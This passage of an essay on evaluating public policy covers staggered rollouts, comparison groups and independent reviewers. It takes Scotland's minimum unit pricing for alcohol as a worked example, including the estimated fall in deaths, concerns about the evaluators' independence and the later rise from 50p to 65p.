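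The review also needs a comparison group, which the council has to arrange before it buys the first house. It could spread the purchases over six years and draw lots among the households that want to sell to set the order. Families still waiting would show how those who moved might have fared had they stayed. Spreading the purchases also leaves money to redirect if the early results are bad. The reviewers should not be officials whose promotion depends on the number of homes bought. A university could do the work for a fee that does not depend on its findings.

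Scotland wrote some of these terms into a law on alcohol prices. *Alcohol (Minimum Pricing) (Scotland) Act 2012*, a Scottish Government report on the policy's first five years, describes how it worked. From May 2018, nobody could sell alcohol for less than 50p a unit (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). The policy would lapse after six years unless the Scottish Parliament voted to keep it, and ministers had to report on its effects after five. The government commissioned a public health agency to lead the evaluation.

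Public Health Scotland's *Minimum unit pricing reduces alcohol-related harm to health* (2023) estimated that the policy had cut deaths directly caused by alcohol by 13.4 per cent and hospital admissions by 4.1 per cent. The falls were largest among men and in the poorest 40 per cent of areas. Drink and Drugs News' *MUP cut alcohol deaths by 13 per cent, claims final report* put alcohol deaths in 2021 at 1,245, the highest figure for almost 15 years, so the policy might have looked like a failure without a comparison. Researchers used England, which had no minimum price, to estimate what would have happened without the policy.

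The evaluation also looked for harm that would not show up in the death figures. The Herald reported that the evaluation found only "limited evidence" of lower consumption among the heaviest drinkers, and that some poorer people with alcohol dependency cut back on food as alcohol prices rose. Government officials had commented on drafts, as Public Health Scotland's later release of those comments showed, so the evaluators were not fully separate from the government. After an opposition politician complained about how the agency had presented its statistics, the UK Statistics Authority judged the report clear and impartial. According to Public Health Scotland's *Update to Minimum Unit Pricing (MUP) for alcohol* (2023), the agency then reworded its summary to clarify that the reductions were estimates.

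The evaluators warned that the benefits would last only if the minimum price kept up with other prices and incomes. Ministers then proposed keeping the policy and raising the price to 65p, as reported in NEN's *Minimum Unit Pricing rise supported*. Parliament agreed in April 2024, and the new price took effect that September. The law set dates for the review but no minimum reduction in deaths for keeping the policy, so members of parliament could have voted the same way on much weaker results.
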